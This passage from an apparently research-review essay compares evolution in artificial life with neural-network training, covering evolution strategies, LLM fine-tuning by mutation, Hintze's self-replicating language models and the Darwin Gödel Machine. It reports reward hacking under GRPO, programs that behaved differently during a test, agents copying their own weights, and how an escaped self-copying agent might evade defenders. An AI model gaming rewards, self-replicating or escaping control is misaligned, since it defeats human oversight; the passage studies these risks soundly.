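Only the population theory predicts that a robust type will drive a faster one to extinction, or that a rare robust mutant can take over. It also predicts that robust populations will carry more variation, because selection removes fewer of their mutants. The robust virus population of Sanjuán and colleagues had about twice as many mutations in the regions they sequenced. *In-Host Flat-like Quasispecies* suggests that this variation can help a virus escape treatment in a patient. A single trained network has no comparable set of variants.

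The two processes also protect different things. Selection in Avida preserves whatever an organism needs to leave descendants under the mutations that occur. Training noise favours weights that can change slightly while the training error stays low, so it does not specifically protect behaviour that the training error does not measure.

Survival of the flattest would occur among AI models only if people or programs repeatedly copied them with random changes and kept copying the ones that still worked. Evolution strategies come closer to this than ordinary copying of weight files, which is exact. They try random changes to the weights and tend to select weights that tolerate them. Quantization changes the weights, but anyone can make the next version from the original file, so rounding errors need not accumulate across generations. When copying introduces so few random changes, the theory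 predicts that the variant people copy most will outcompete the others even if it is fragile.

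## Evolution strategies and neuroevolution as a bridge to gradient training

Some researchers train networks by mutating the weights, a form of neuroevolution. If this produces the same networks as gradient descent, experiments on mutation and selection are also evidence about models trained the ordinary way. Whether the networks match depends mainly on the size of the mutations and how the method combines the results.

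### The algorithm

In the earliest evolution strategies, from the 1960s, one parent had one mutated offspring, and the better of the two became the next parent. Newer versions combine many offspring. The one that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to neural networks repeats four steps:

1. For each of n offspring, draw a list ε of random numbers, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
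2. Give offspring i the weights θ + σε_i, where θ stands for the parent's weights and σ for the mutation size.
3. Run each offspring on the task and record its score F_i.
4. Discard the offspring and replace the parent's weights by

θ + (α / nσ) · Σ F_i · ε_i

where α is a step size. Each offspring pulls the parent towards its own mutation, and the pull is proportional to its score.

Suppose there is one weight, σ is 0.1, and two offspring with ε = 1 and ε = −1 score 6 and 4. The sum is 6 − 4 = 2, so the weight rises by α · 2/(2 · 0.1) = 10α. The score changed by 2 over a distance of 0.2, which is a slope of 10, so the update is an ordinary gradient step, although no one calculated a gradient. The worse offspring contributed as much to this step as the better one, whereas in Avida a poor variant merely dies out.

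### Climbing the average of a cloud

The strategy does not quite climb the parent's own score. It climbs J, the average score over the whole cloud of possible mutants around the parent. For a single weight, this takes only a few lines to show. If p(z) is the probability density of a mutant with weight z, then

J(θ) = ∫ F(z) · p(z) dz

Moving the parent θ shifts the bell curve p but doesn't change F. The derivative of p(z) with respect to θ is p(z) · (z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, the slope of J is the average of F · ε/σ, which step 4 estimates from n samples. The method doesn't use the slope of F, so it also works when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

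With tiny mutations, the cloud's average score is almost the same as the parent's. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) compares the formula with finite differences, the textbook method of estimating a slope, which subtracts the parent's score from each F_i. Because the mutations average out to zero, the subtraction matters less as the population grows.

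With larger mutations, the best place for the cloud can be somewhere else entirely. Take a score with two bell-shaped peaks, one at w = 0 with height 2 and width 0.1, and one at w = 3 with height 1 and width 1. Averaging over the cloud lowers a peak of height H and width s to

H · s / √(s² + σ²)

| Mutation size σ | Average on the tall peak | Average on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
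| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The table gives values for each peak by itself. Above a σ of about 0.18, the broad peak is better. A strategy that starts on the tall peak may still stay there because it only climbs locally, as happens at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, the average no longer has a separate summit at the tall peak, and the parent moves to the broad one.

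This looks like survival of the flattest, but as in gradient training, a single set of weights has moved.

### Early tests on deep networks

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The method beat published results for A3C, a gradient-based method, on 23 games and did worse on 28. It needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most games, though it partly offset this by doing less computation per game. Its main advantage was that many computers could share the work, because they only had to send each other scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18 cores.

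In the same year, Such and colleagues trained deep networks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individuals and mutates copies of them instead of averaging. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the robustness of weights found by evolution strategies, the genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based method. They used each method to train ten humanoid controllers, each with about 167,000 weights, to roughly the same score. They measured robustness by making 1,000 mutants of each controller and dividing the median mutant's score by the original's.

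The controllers from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than the others, as the cloud argument predicts. The researchers had taken σ from Salimans and colleagues, who chose it for performance, not robustness. More surprisingly, the genetic algorithm's controllers were the least robust of all, even under the much smaller mutations they had evolved with (0.00224 per weight, against 0.02 for the evolution strategy). Gradient training, which involved no random mutation of weights, produced more robust networks than this form of mutation and selection did.

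So mutation and selection do not automatically produce robustness. The genetic algorithm kept the top 5 per cent of 12,501 individuals based on their own scores, regardless of how their mutants would have scored. Larger mutations might have favoured robust lineages, as in Avida, but Lehman and colleagues report that these mutations destabilised the run because too few offspring still worked.

Seeking robustness can also be a mistake if the goal is a single good network rather than a good group of mutants. In one artificial landscape, shaped like a ring of high scores around a hole, the evolution strategy with large mutations moved its parent to the middle of the hole. Most of the mutants landed on the ring and scored well, while the parent had the lowest possible score.

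### When mutation equals noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a stricter connection for an even simpler procedure. It needs no population. A single network receives a random mutation of size σ in every weight. If the error U does not rise, the mutant replaces the original. If the error rises by ΔU, the mutant still replaces it with probability

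e^(−βΔU)

where a larger β makes the procedure less forgiving.

To see why this amounts to gradient descent, consider one weight w on a slope g. Mutations up and down the slope are equally common. The procedure accepts all the downhill ones, but it turns away a small share of the uphill ones, about βgε for a mutation of size ε. On average, then, the weight moves downhill in each step by

(βσ²/2) · g

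which is a gradient step with step size βσ²/2. With a slope of 2, β = 10 and σ = 0.01, the average step is 0.001, while a typical mutation moves the weight by 0.01. A single step is therefore mostly noise. But as with selection and chance in a population, the steady effect catches up, here after 100 steps if the slope stays the same.

If the procedure never accepts a worse mutant, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. This is a form of clipped gradient descent.

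The proof applies to any network architecture, but it requires the error to be a fixed function of the weights and is exact only as the mutations shrink to zero. Whitelam and colleagues tested it with small but finite mutations on a network of 90 weights and on one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but their average stayed close to it. In the larger network, averaging 100 runs produced nearly the same weights as gradient descent. With large mutations, the results no longer matched gradient descent, although the networks could still learn.

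Here, "on average" means averaged over runs. The noise makes each run end with different weights, and the average network need not be one that any run produced. If long runs settled in different valleys of the loss landscape, their average could lie on the ridge between them. Biological lineages have no such average. The researchers also say that the equivalence does not extend to more complicated schemes, such as those where networks in a population communicate or mutations alter a network's structure.

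### Fine-tuning language models by mutation

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried evolution strategies on all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used only 30 offspring per generation, while Salimans and colleagues had used about 10,000 for far smaller networks. For years, few people had expected the method to work on language models, because they have so many weights to mutate.

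The main task was Countdown, where a model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The researchers compared the evolution strategy with reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on such tasks. In one variant, GRPO, the model produces a group of answers to each question, and gradient steps make the better answers more likely. When both methods evaluated the same number of practice questions, the evolution strategy improved accuracy over the original models by 36.4 per cent on average, and GRPO by about 21 per cent. The smallest model reached 14.4 per cent accuracy with the evolution strategy and 0.3 per cent with GRPO.

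Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), an independent group at Berkeley, reported less favourable results for evolution strategies in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the code of Qiu and colleagues on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher than the evolution strategy in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were small (56.4 against 53.0 per cent for one model on Countdown), but the other model reached 37.6 per cent on Countdown with GRPO and only 15.2 per cent with the evolution strategy. Abdi and colleagues think that different implementations, settings or test procedures may explain why their results differ from those of Qiu and colleagues. The results so far suggest that mutation can compete with gradient training on such tasks, even though it uses no information from inside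 the network, but they don't establish that it is better.

Another obstacle was the number of random values needed to make the mutations. A language model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices, and each offspring would need a new random number for every entry. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) presents a method called EGGROLL, which builds each mutation by multiplying two thin random matrices. When these are as thin as possible, mutating a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each mutation can then change the matrix only in very limited ways, but the update adds many mutations together, and with enough offspring the sum no longer has that limit.

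Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at a width of 4,096 the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the random error of the update, provided that the score changes roughly linearly within the cloud. They also cut the number of tests per mutation from two to one. Given the same running time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none.

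### Why thirty offspring can be enough

Thirty mutants are too few to measure the slope in billions of directions. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with that of Qiu and colleagues, fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. Early on, a good share of the mutants beat the parent. Later practically none did, but the parent kept improving. This contradicts the explanation they were testing, that a large pre-trained model is surrounded by so many improvements that a few of the thirty mutants will happen to be better than the parent.

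Their explanation is that in a space with so many dimensions, all random mutations have almost the same length, so they all lose about the same amount from leaving the region that training has tuned. The mutations' scores still differ according to how far each one happens to point uphill. When the strategy averages the mutations, the uphill parts add up while the rest largely cancels.

The cancelling is easier to follow with numbers. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, and a version of the formula that first subtracts the average score of the offspring and divides by their standard deviation. A loss that all the offspring share therefore drops out. If the score depended only on the slope, then in a model with d weights the parent would move by

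α uphill, and α · √((d − 1)/n) sideways

Now suppose that moving uphill by a distance σ gains one point, and that every offspring loses ten points because of its distance from the parent. Even the best of thirty offspring usually gains only about two points from the slope, so it ends up about eight points worse than the parent. The updated parent moves uphill by half of σ, which gains half a point. It is only about 9 per cent as far from the old weights as an offspring is, and this kind of loss grows with the square of the distance, so it loses about 0.08 points. The net gain is about 0.42 points.

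With n offspring, the gain in this example is

0.5 − 2.5/n

It is zero for five offspring and 0.42 for thirty. Ten thousand would raise it only to 0.50, for 333 times the work of thirty. The number of weights matters only through its effect on how much damage a random mutation does, which is ten points in the example. If most of the weights have little effect on the task, billions of them can be no worse than thousands. Salimans and colleagues similarly pointed out in 2017 that duplicating every input and weight of a simple model doubles the number of dimensions without making the problem harder, as long as one scales the noise to match. Errors in measuring the scores would reduce the gain in the example. They also explain why smaller mutations did not help in the Sudoku experiment. More of the offspring beat the parent, but the differences between them were too small to detect through the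 measurement errors, and training made less progress.

Dailey and colleagues checked two of the steps directly. They tested 300 mutations, each at several sizes. Mutations that did better than others when small also tended to do better when large, even where every large mutation was worse than the parent. They also ran a version that moved the parent a short way toward the best of thirty offspring. It made progress, but clearly less than averaging did.

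This is the section's most important finding for the comparison with artificial life. If every mutant is worse than its parent, ordinary selection has no better variant to favor, so a population of digital organisms would usually stop improving. An evolution strategy keeps improving because it combines information from all thirty mutants. In this regime it behaves more like gradient descent than like evolution, even though its update approximates the gradient very poorly.

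The experiment also complicates the claim that evolution strategies find robust weights. Mutations of the usual size barely changed the original model's average score, but they consistently lowered the score of the model fine-tuned for 500 generations, by several standard deviations on Sudoku. This may be because the original model had less skill to lose. The experiment had no gradient-trained model for comparison, so it can't show which method left the weights more fragile. Still, the robustness that Lehman and colleagues saw in walking robots may not carry over to language models.

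### Forgetting

With 7 billion weights and thirty offspring, the formula makes the sideways movement in one generation about 15,000 times as long as the uphill movement. The uphill steps add up faster over many generations, but after 500 generations the weights would still have moved almost 700 times as far sideways as uphill. This does little harm to performance on the scored task, because a harmful direction eventually lowers the scores, but it can damage other abilities that the scores don't measure.

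Abdi and colleagues measured this kind of damage. While they trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, they also tested it on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the right continuation of an everyday situation. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended up about 10 per cent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. It had changed nearly all of them, while GRPO had left about 95 per cent almost unchanged.

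The pattern resembles genetic drift in traits that selection does not act on. But the evidence that drift caused the forgetting is only a correlation from one model and one older ability. GRPO's stability may also come partly from a penalty that developers often add for departing from the original model.

Qiu and colleagues had reported that their method changed a model's behaviour less than GRPO did. In a second experiment, they rewarded a model with 7 billion weights for short answers. At about the same reward, the evolution strategy had shifted the probabilities of the model's answers from those of the original model roughly half as much as GRPO had. But they measured this on questions like those used in training, so they could have missed losses elsewhere. The two results are compatible, and a developer who cares about a model's safety training would have to test separately whether it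 had survived, whichever method they used.

### Reward hacking

The reward in the same experiment depended only on the length of the answer, so a model could earn it by writing nonsense. Models trained with GRPO sometimes did this, producing short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model prevented it. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, and none of its runs, four for each setting, led to reward hacking.

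Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cloud of mutants is the reason. If a trick works only with very particular weights, most mutants near it will fail, and the average score will be low. This is plausible, but averaging protects only against fragile tricks. If a trick survives mutation as well as the intended behaviour does and scores higher, averaging favours it. The programs in the Z80 soup that behaved differently during a test had also evolved under mutation. One task with a crude reward is weak evidence for a general advantage, and Lehman and colleagues' ring shows that averaging over mutants can lead to a result that nobody wanted.

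### One parent, no lineages

All thirty offspring in these experiments share a parent, and none of them reproduces. They run separately, and the training program deletes them once it has their scores. Whitelam and colleagues need only one network at a time. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues has competing lines of descent, but an individual's score depends only on the task, and no individual can take anything from another.

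The mathematical link between mutation and gradient training therefore concerns how weights change during a single run. It is relevant to whether the weights end up robust, how far untested abilities drift, and which tricks earn reward. Parasites and cheats arise only if individuals affect one another's chances of leaving copies, and an evolution strategy has no equivalent. A laboratory that replaced GRPO with an evolution strategy would add random mutation to its training but would not change the number of models competing for users.

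## Experiments in which language models reproduce

In an evolution strategy, the networks play no part in their own copying. Hintze instead tested a language model that produces its own offspring. His preprint is the closest direct test so far of whether language models can evolve as digital organisms do. The answer depends mostly on what the offspring inherit.

### Five ways to make a copy

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
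|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All the weights | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Text genome | A text that guides the training of new weights | Errors in writing the text | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Mutated weights | The weights, with random changes | The copying program | Copying a file | Dies out, stalls or stops mutating |
| Teaching | A text genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Days of computing | Knowledge passes on only in part |
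| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

AI agents have already copied their own weights in tests, as Müller and colleagues point out.

The text genome goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, both as instructions for building the offspring and as a text to copy into it. In Hintze's system, the model has memorised such a text and writes it out. The surrounding software runs the text as a program, which trains a new network to write the same text. Because the model samples each token from a probability distribution, it sometimes writes a wrong character, which the offspring inherits.

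Hintze first followed a model of about 1.2 million weights for three generations. Each generation produced 20 genomes, of which 14 or 15 were exact copies. The errors in the others were all fatal, because nearly all of the text was program code. He then added passages that the computer copies but never executes. An error in one of them did no harm and was inherited by all 20 of the mutant's children, so the system had heritable variation.

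A language model had written the ancestral genome, and Hintze asked other models to write one too. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized models with published weights. None of the eighteen models he ran on local computers succeeded.

### Selection for accurate copying

To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator with about 27,000 weights. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines, or genes, that set the network's size and details of its training, so a mutation could change the copying slightly without breaking it.

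Every organism received the same computing budget B in each generation. Its own training used up C, and each offspring cost a further R, so it had

(B − C) / R

offspring, rounded down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1 (in trillions of calculations), the ancestor had 24. The software then drew the next generation at random from everyone's offspring.

Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, mainly through two mutations. The first made the network wider. Training then took more resources, so its carrier had only 21 offspring, but 12 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second increased the step size in training, and 21 of its carrier's 25 offspring were exact copies. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations. Hintze reports only one such population, and it shrank to between 7 and 12 viable organisms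 in the early generations. Chance may therefore have affected which mutations spread, although both gave a large advantage.

An earlier version chose parents by how little compute their training used, without counting viable offspring. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. A breeder who selects for a proxy for fitness can thus eliminate the ability to replicate.

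### What selection ignores

Hintze also followed single lines of descent, in which the best child always replaced its parent, even if it was worse than the parent. One genome carried a short story that no program ever read. Selection for accurate copying with little computation cut the computation per copy more than 20,000-fold. The network lost its attention layer, which relates each token to earlier ones, because it could copy the genome without that layer. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Organisms in Tierra had also become shorter when only copying mattered.

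A second genome carried 100 facts, and at first its model answered questions about all of them correctly. After 300 steps without selection for knowledge, mutations had altered 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

In the third lineage, selection acted on a table of 64 entries that controlled an agent in a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A blind spot kept the agent from telling the blocks apart at a glance, so it needed to remember what it had seen. The first table handled 47.5 per cent of the trials correctly, and the best possible table without memory handles 77.5 per cent. After 107 steps, the lineage had a table that handled every trial correctly.

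This result shows that a language model can supply the copying and variation that adaptation requires, but it shows little about how language models themselves would adapt. The software scored the table directly, and the same search without a language model improved about as fast. Hintze had also added a device that concentrated copying errors in the table, at about four changes per copy, and left the rest of the genome mostly intact. He expects adaptation would have been much slower without it. Selection did not preserve the device, and by step 97 a mutation had left it unable to write three of the table's twelve letters.

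### When the weights are the genome

Training a new network for every copy takes a lot of compute, so Hintze tried passing on the weights instead. The model writes a program that copies its weights with a few random changes. The program also contains a table for the block game, but the offspring inherits only the weights and writes its own program.

The network had 10,761 weights. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, which ranged from about one changed weight per copy to one per 31 copies. Each population had 100 members and ran for up to 5,000 generations. At every rate, viable organisms at first succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and improved to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of viable organisms fell, most quickly at the highest rate, where most populations died out.

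Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them, until the population can no longer reproduce. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, describe similar extinctions in Avida. Of 100 populations with ten members, 47 died out, while every population with at least thirty survived. The small populations had accumulated slightly harmful insertions, which lengthened their genomes and so increased the number of errors per copy. When LaBar and Adami held the number of errors per genome constant, another 100 populations of ten all survived.

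Hintze's populations were larger, but copying depended on most of the program text. Random changes to the weights therefore damaged copying far more often than they improved the table.

Twelve populations at the highest rate neither died out nor kept adapting. In each of them, a mutation made the program skip the step that changes the weights, and from then on every copy was exact. A short calculation shows why such a mutant can take over. Handling one more trial correctly multiplied an organism's fitness by 1.2. If a sixth of a mutating organism's children are not viable, an organism that stops mutating has

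1 / (1 − 1/6) = 1.2

times as many viable children, so it gains as much as it would from one more trial. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations under that rule died out.

### Why selection lowers mutation rates

Clune, Misevic and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect in Avida (*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, 2008). They first held the mutation rate constant in populations of 3,600 organisms, each with 100 instructions. After about 15,000 generations, populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome copy had the highest fitness.

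They then let the rate vary and be inherited. Populations ended up far below the best rate whether they started above or below it, and those that started above passed through it on the way down. Even the more successful group ended with a typical fitness about seven billion times lower than that of populations held at the best rate. Each rewarded function doubled an organism's speed in this experiment, so the gap is about 33 doublings.

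In a direct competition, Clune and colleagues put organisms with the mutation rate that worked best in the long term against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The non-mutators won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. At the mutators' rate of 4.6 mutations per copy, only about one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The mutators suffer this harm in every generation, while a useful mutation may take far longer to appear.

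In simplified environments where each small step towards a better genome helped, or where only a narrow gap separated the good genomes, populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate. Where organisms had to pass through several bad intermediate forms to reach a better one, the mutation rate evolved to be far too low. The lower rate then made the next improvement even less likely to appear, which gave still less mutable organisms more time to take over.

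### Why a program can reach zero

The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero. According to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, one reason is that cells need time and energy for proofreading and repair. Another is the "drift barrier", which *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* attributes to the biologist Michael Lynch. As copying becomes more accurate, fewer harmful mutations remain to prevent, so each further improvement brings a smaller advantage.

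Suppose that harmful mutations make one in 100,000 of a lineage's offspring unviable. Perfect copying could then increase its number of viable offspring by only 0.001 per cent. In a population of 10,000, chance is too strong for selection to favour such a small gain reliably. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* puts the limit at 1/N, the chance that a single mutant with no advantage takes over a population of N. Mutation rates far above this limit, however, can fall quickly. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes an experiment in which asexual populations without one of their DNA repair systems soon evolved lower rates by other means.

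Neither obstacle applies to Hintze's weight-copying programs. Computers copy files exactly by default, so accurate copying takes no extra work. A single error can also disable the mutation step, which drops the mutation rate to zero without intermediate improvements. In the experiment by Clune and colleagues, mutation could only multiply the inherited rate by some factor, so the rate could never reach exactly zero.

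Engineers who let mutation rates evolve have often seen them decay until progress stops. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu, 2022) proposes judging each rate by the best mutant it produces in a group. For example, if nine of ten mutants lose one point each and the other gains five, the average change is −0.4 points, which is worse than not mutating, but this method credits the rate with the best mutant's gain of five points.

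*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) took another approach. Its networks generate the changes to their own copies and pass on how large those changes should be, but a little constant noise keeps variation from disappearing. When the researchers reversed the controls in a pole-balancing task, the populations became more varied and recovered in all ten runs. In a walking task, variation fell sharply after each breakthrough. Variation therefore doesn't have to decay to zero, but in both cases people designed the safeguard.

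### Teaching a child

All these replicators were tiny. Hintze used a realistic language model as the parent, Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights. He first had to fine-tune it to write out a genome, because it was too small to compose one. The child had the same architecture but began with random weights and learned from text that the parent generated.

With about 2 billion tokens of this text, the child recovered roughly a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. If the parent scored 70 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25, for example, a child with 40 per cent would have recovered

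(40 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 1/3

of the margin. It learned the genome much sooner. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the genomes it wrote were viable.

The child agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's own unprompted output, and it kept more of the facts the parent was surest of. Hintze expects further losses in each generation, since the grandchild would learn only from what the child can still produce, but he did not measure a second generation. His data also do not show whether more training would close the gap between child and parent. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits just as well.

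Teaching this child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor and cost $100 to $200. Hintze estimates that teaching 100 children better, with 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A well-funded laboratory could do this much faster, but anyone who has the weight file can make a perfect copy almost for free.

### What this means for runaway evolution

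Hintze's results suggest that selection could slow or even stop the evolution of AI systems that copy themselves, whereas people who fear runaway evolution often assume it would keep improving them. A lineage that copies its weights benefits from copying them more exactly, and if it reaches perfect accuracy, it stops evolving. An escaped agent could still multiply and do harm with the abilities it already had.

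The brake also depends on most changes being harmful. Random changes to code or weights usually are, but an AI system that redesigned its copies might improve them more often than it damaged them. The transmission term in the Price equation would then be positive, and lineages that changed more could outgrow those that stayed the same. Developers can also maintain variation deliberately by trying many versions and keeping the best, much as Kumar and colleagues judged each mutation rate by the best result it produced.

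A changing environment could have a similar effect. If defenders learned to recognise one copy of an escaped agent, they could recognise every identical copy, and only lineages that still varied could adapt. But a changing environment would not necessarily produce the best rate of variation. Clune and colleagues changed the rewards periodically in some Avida experiments, and mutation rates still ended up too low.

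Hintze thinks that small models deserve more attention than large ones, because evolving them takes little enough compute to be practical and somebody could select them for a harmful task instead of a game. But the smallest model that wrote a replicator in his tests had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one he used for teaching. He kept his own organisms isolated from the network and from one another.

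Hintze's evidence comes from one author and one set of software. A language model wrote the genomes and the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed its work. The software that he calls "the box" also supplied the training, the sampling and the rules of competition, and an escaped agent could not count on any of these. Other groups have reached some of the same results with neural networks that were not language models. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes networks that copied themselves exactly and could not evolve until the researchers added mutations. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), Shvartzman and Ram let 1,000 networks copy their own 100-bit genotypes for 6,000 generations. The networks' copying errors were enough for the population to adapt, and the mutation rate evolved too. But each network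 started its training with fresh random weights, so this experiment did not test inherited weights either.

The most important gap is that Hintze did not test the mode in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on texts that are themselves inherited and varied. The copy would keep nearly all of the parent's abilities, and each generation would need one fine-tuning run instead of a full training run. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what the parent had learned. It could still count as evolution by natural selection under Godfrey-Smith's looser conditions, which do not require variation to be random. People already do something similar when they fine-tune published models, except that they choose the texts. In the twelve frozen populations, selection favoured skipping mutation. Whether it would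 also favour skipping fine-tuning would depend on how often fine-tuning produced a copy that spread better than its parent.

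## Evolutionary search over programs, models and agents

In twelve of Hintze's populations, selection stopped evolution by favouring programs that no longer changed. Engineers who use evolution as a search method avoid this by keeping the source of variation separate from what selection acts on. Their software makes changed versions of a program, scores them and keeps the good ones, so a program can't spread by not changing. In recent systems, a language model makes the changes. A search of this kind may still improve quickly at first and then level off, as digital organisms did.

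### How to detect a novelty plateau

A population can keep producing new adaptations after its best score has stopped rising, and it can change constantly without producing any. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) therefore measures how long innovations last. Each genotype has a counter that rises by one for every time step the genotype exists. If three genotypes have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps, the diversity D is 3, the total activity is 150 and the mean activity is 50.

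Useless genotypes can persist by luck. To find out for how long, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" next to each simulation, with the same number and timing of births and deaths but no effect of a genotype on its own success. Suppose that genotypes in the shadow hardly ever last 30 steps. One that passes 30 in the real run is then probably good at something. New activity adds up the counters a of genotypes that have recently passed this level, and divides by the diversity:

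A_new = (1/D) · Σ a, for all genotypes with a₀ ≤ a ≤ a₁

If the window runs from 30 to 45, only the genotype aged 40 counts, and the result is about 13. In a system without a plateau, new activity stays positive while diversity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues found this pattern in the fossil record, where they counted taxonomic families instead of genotypes. They did not find it in Echo, a simulation whose agents fight, trade and mate, although they had considered Echo especially promising. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not reach the unbounded class either. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, the usual explanation is that organisms in Tierra and Avida adapt rapidly and exhaust what a fairly simple environment offers. For example, once an Avida organism computes all nine rewarded functions, it can gain only by copying itself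 faster.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) showed in *The MODES Toolbox* that the older statistics can mislead. If selection preserves one genotype unchanged, its counter keeps rising and pulls up the mean, although nothing new has appeared. A weight file that people kept copying for years would have the same effect. Dolson and colleagues prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, and they measure change, novelty, complexity and ecology (the diversity of coexisting types) separately. For example, a population that alternates between two types shows change but no novelty. They tested the measures on Avida and on an abstract model of fitness landscapes, and the results fitted what they already knew about both.

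All these measures depend on what one counts. An Avida population can replace one genotype with another indefinitely while computing the same nine functions. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) points out that algorithms that search only for novelty can generate it without any evident pressure to adapt. A language model can presumably write endless variants of a program too, so new code is weak evidence of new abilities. Researchers do not fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution, but according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems eventually reach a plateau in complexity.

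### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its population consists of coding agents that all run on the same language model, whose weights never change. The agents differ in the surrounding code, which includes their tools, instructions and way of working. The original agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

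Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The software draws a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original one.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The software tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

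An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n the number of its children that can still edit code. Suppose that the archive holds three agents. One solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four working children, while the other two solve 40 and 20 per cent and have none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances are 24, 65 and 11 per cent. The best agent is not the likeliest parent, because the search has already tried it four times.

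No agent leaves the archive, so selection affects only which agents reproduce. The factor 1/(1 + n), which Zhang and colleagues call a "novelty bonus", depends on how often an agent has reproduced, not on how different it is from other agents. It therefore spreads the search over many lines of descent.

### What the archive and self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which contains problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. The table shows how the best agent after 80 rounds scored on the tasks used in the search.

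| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
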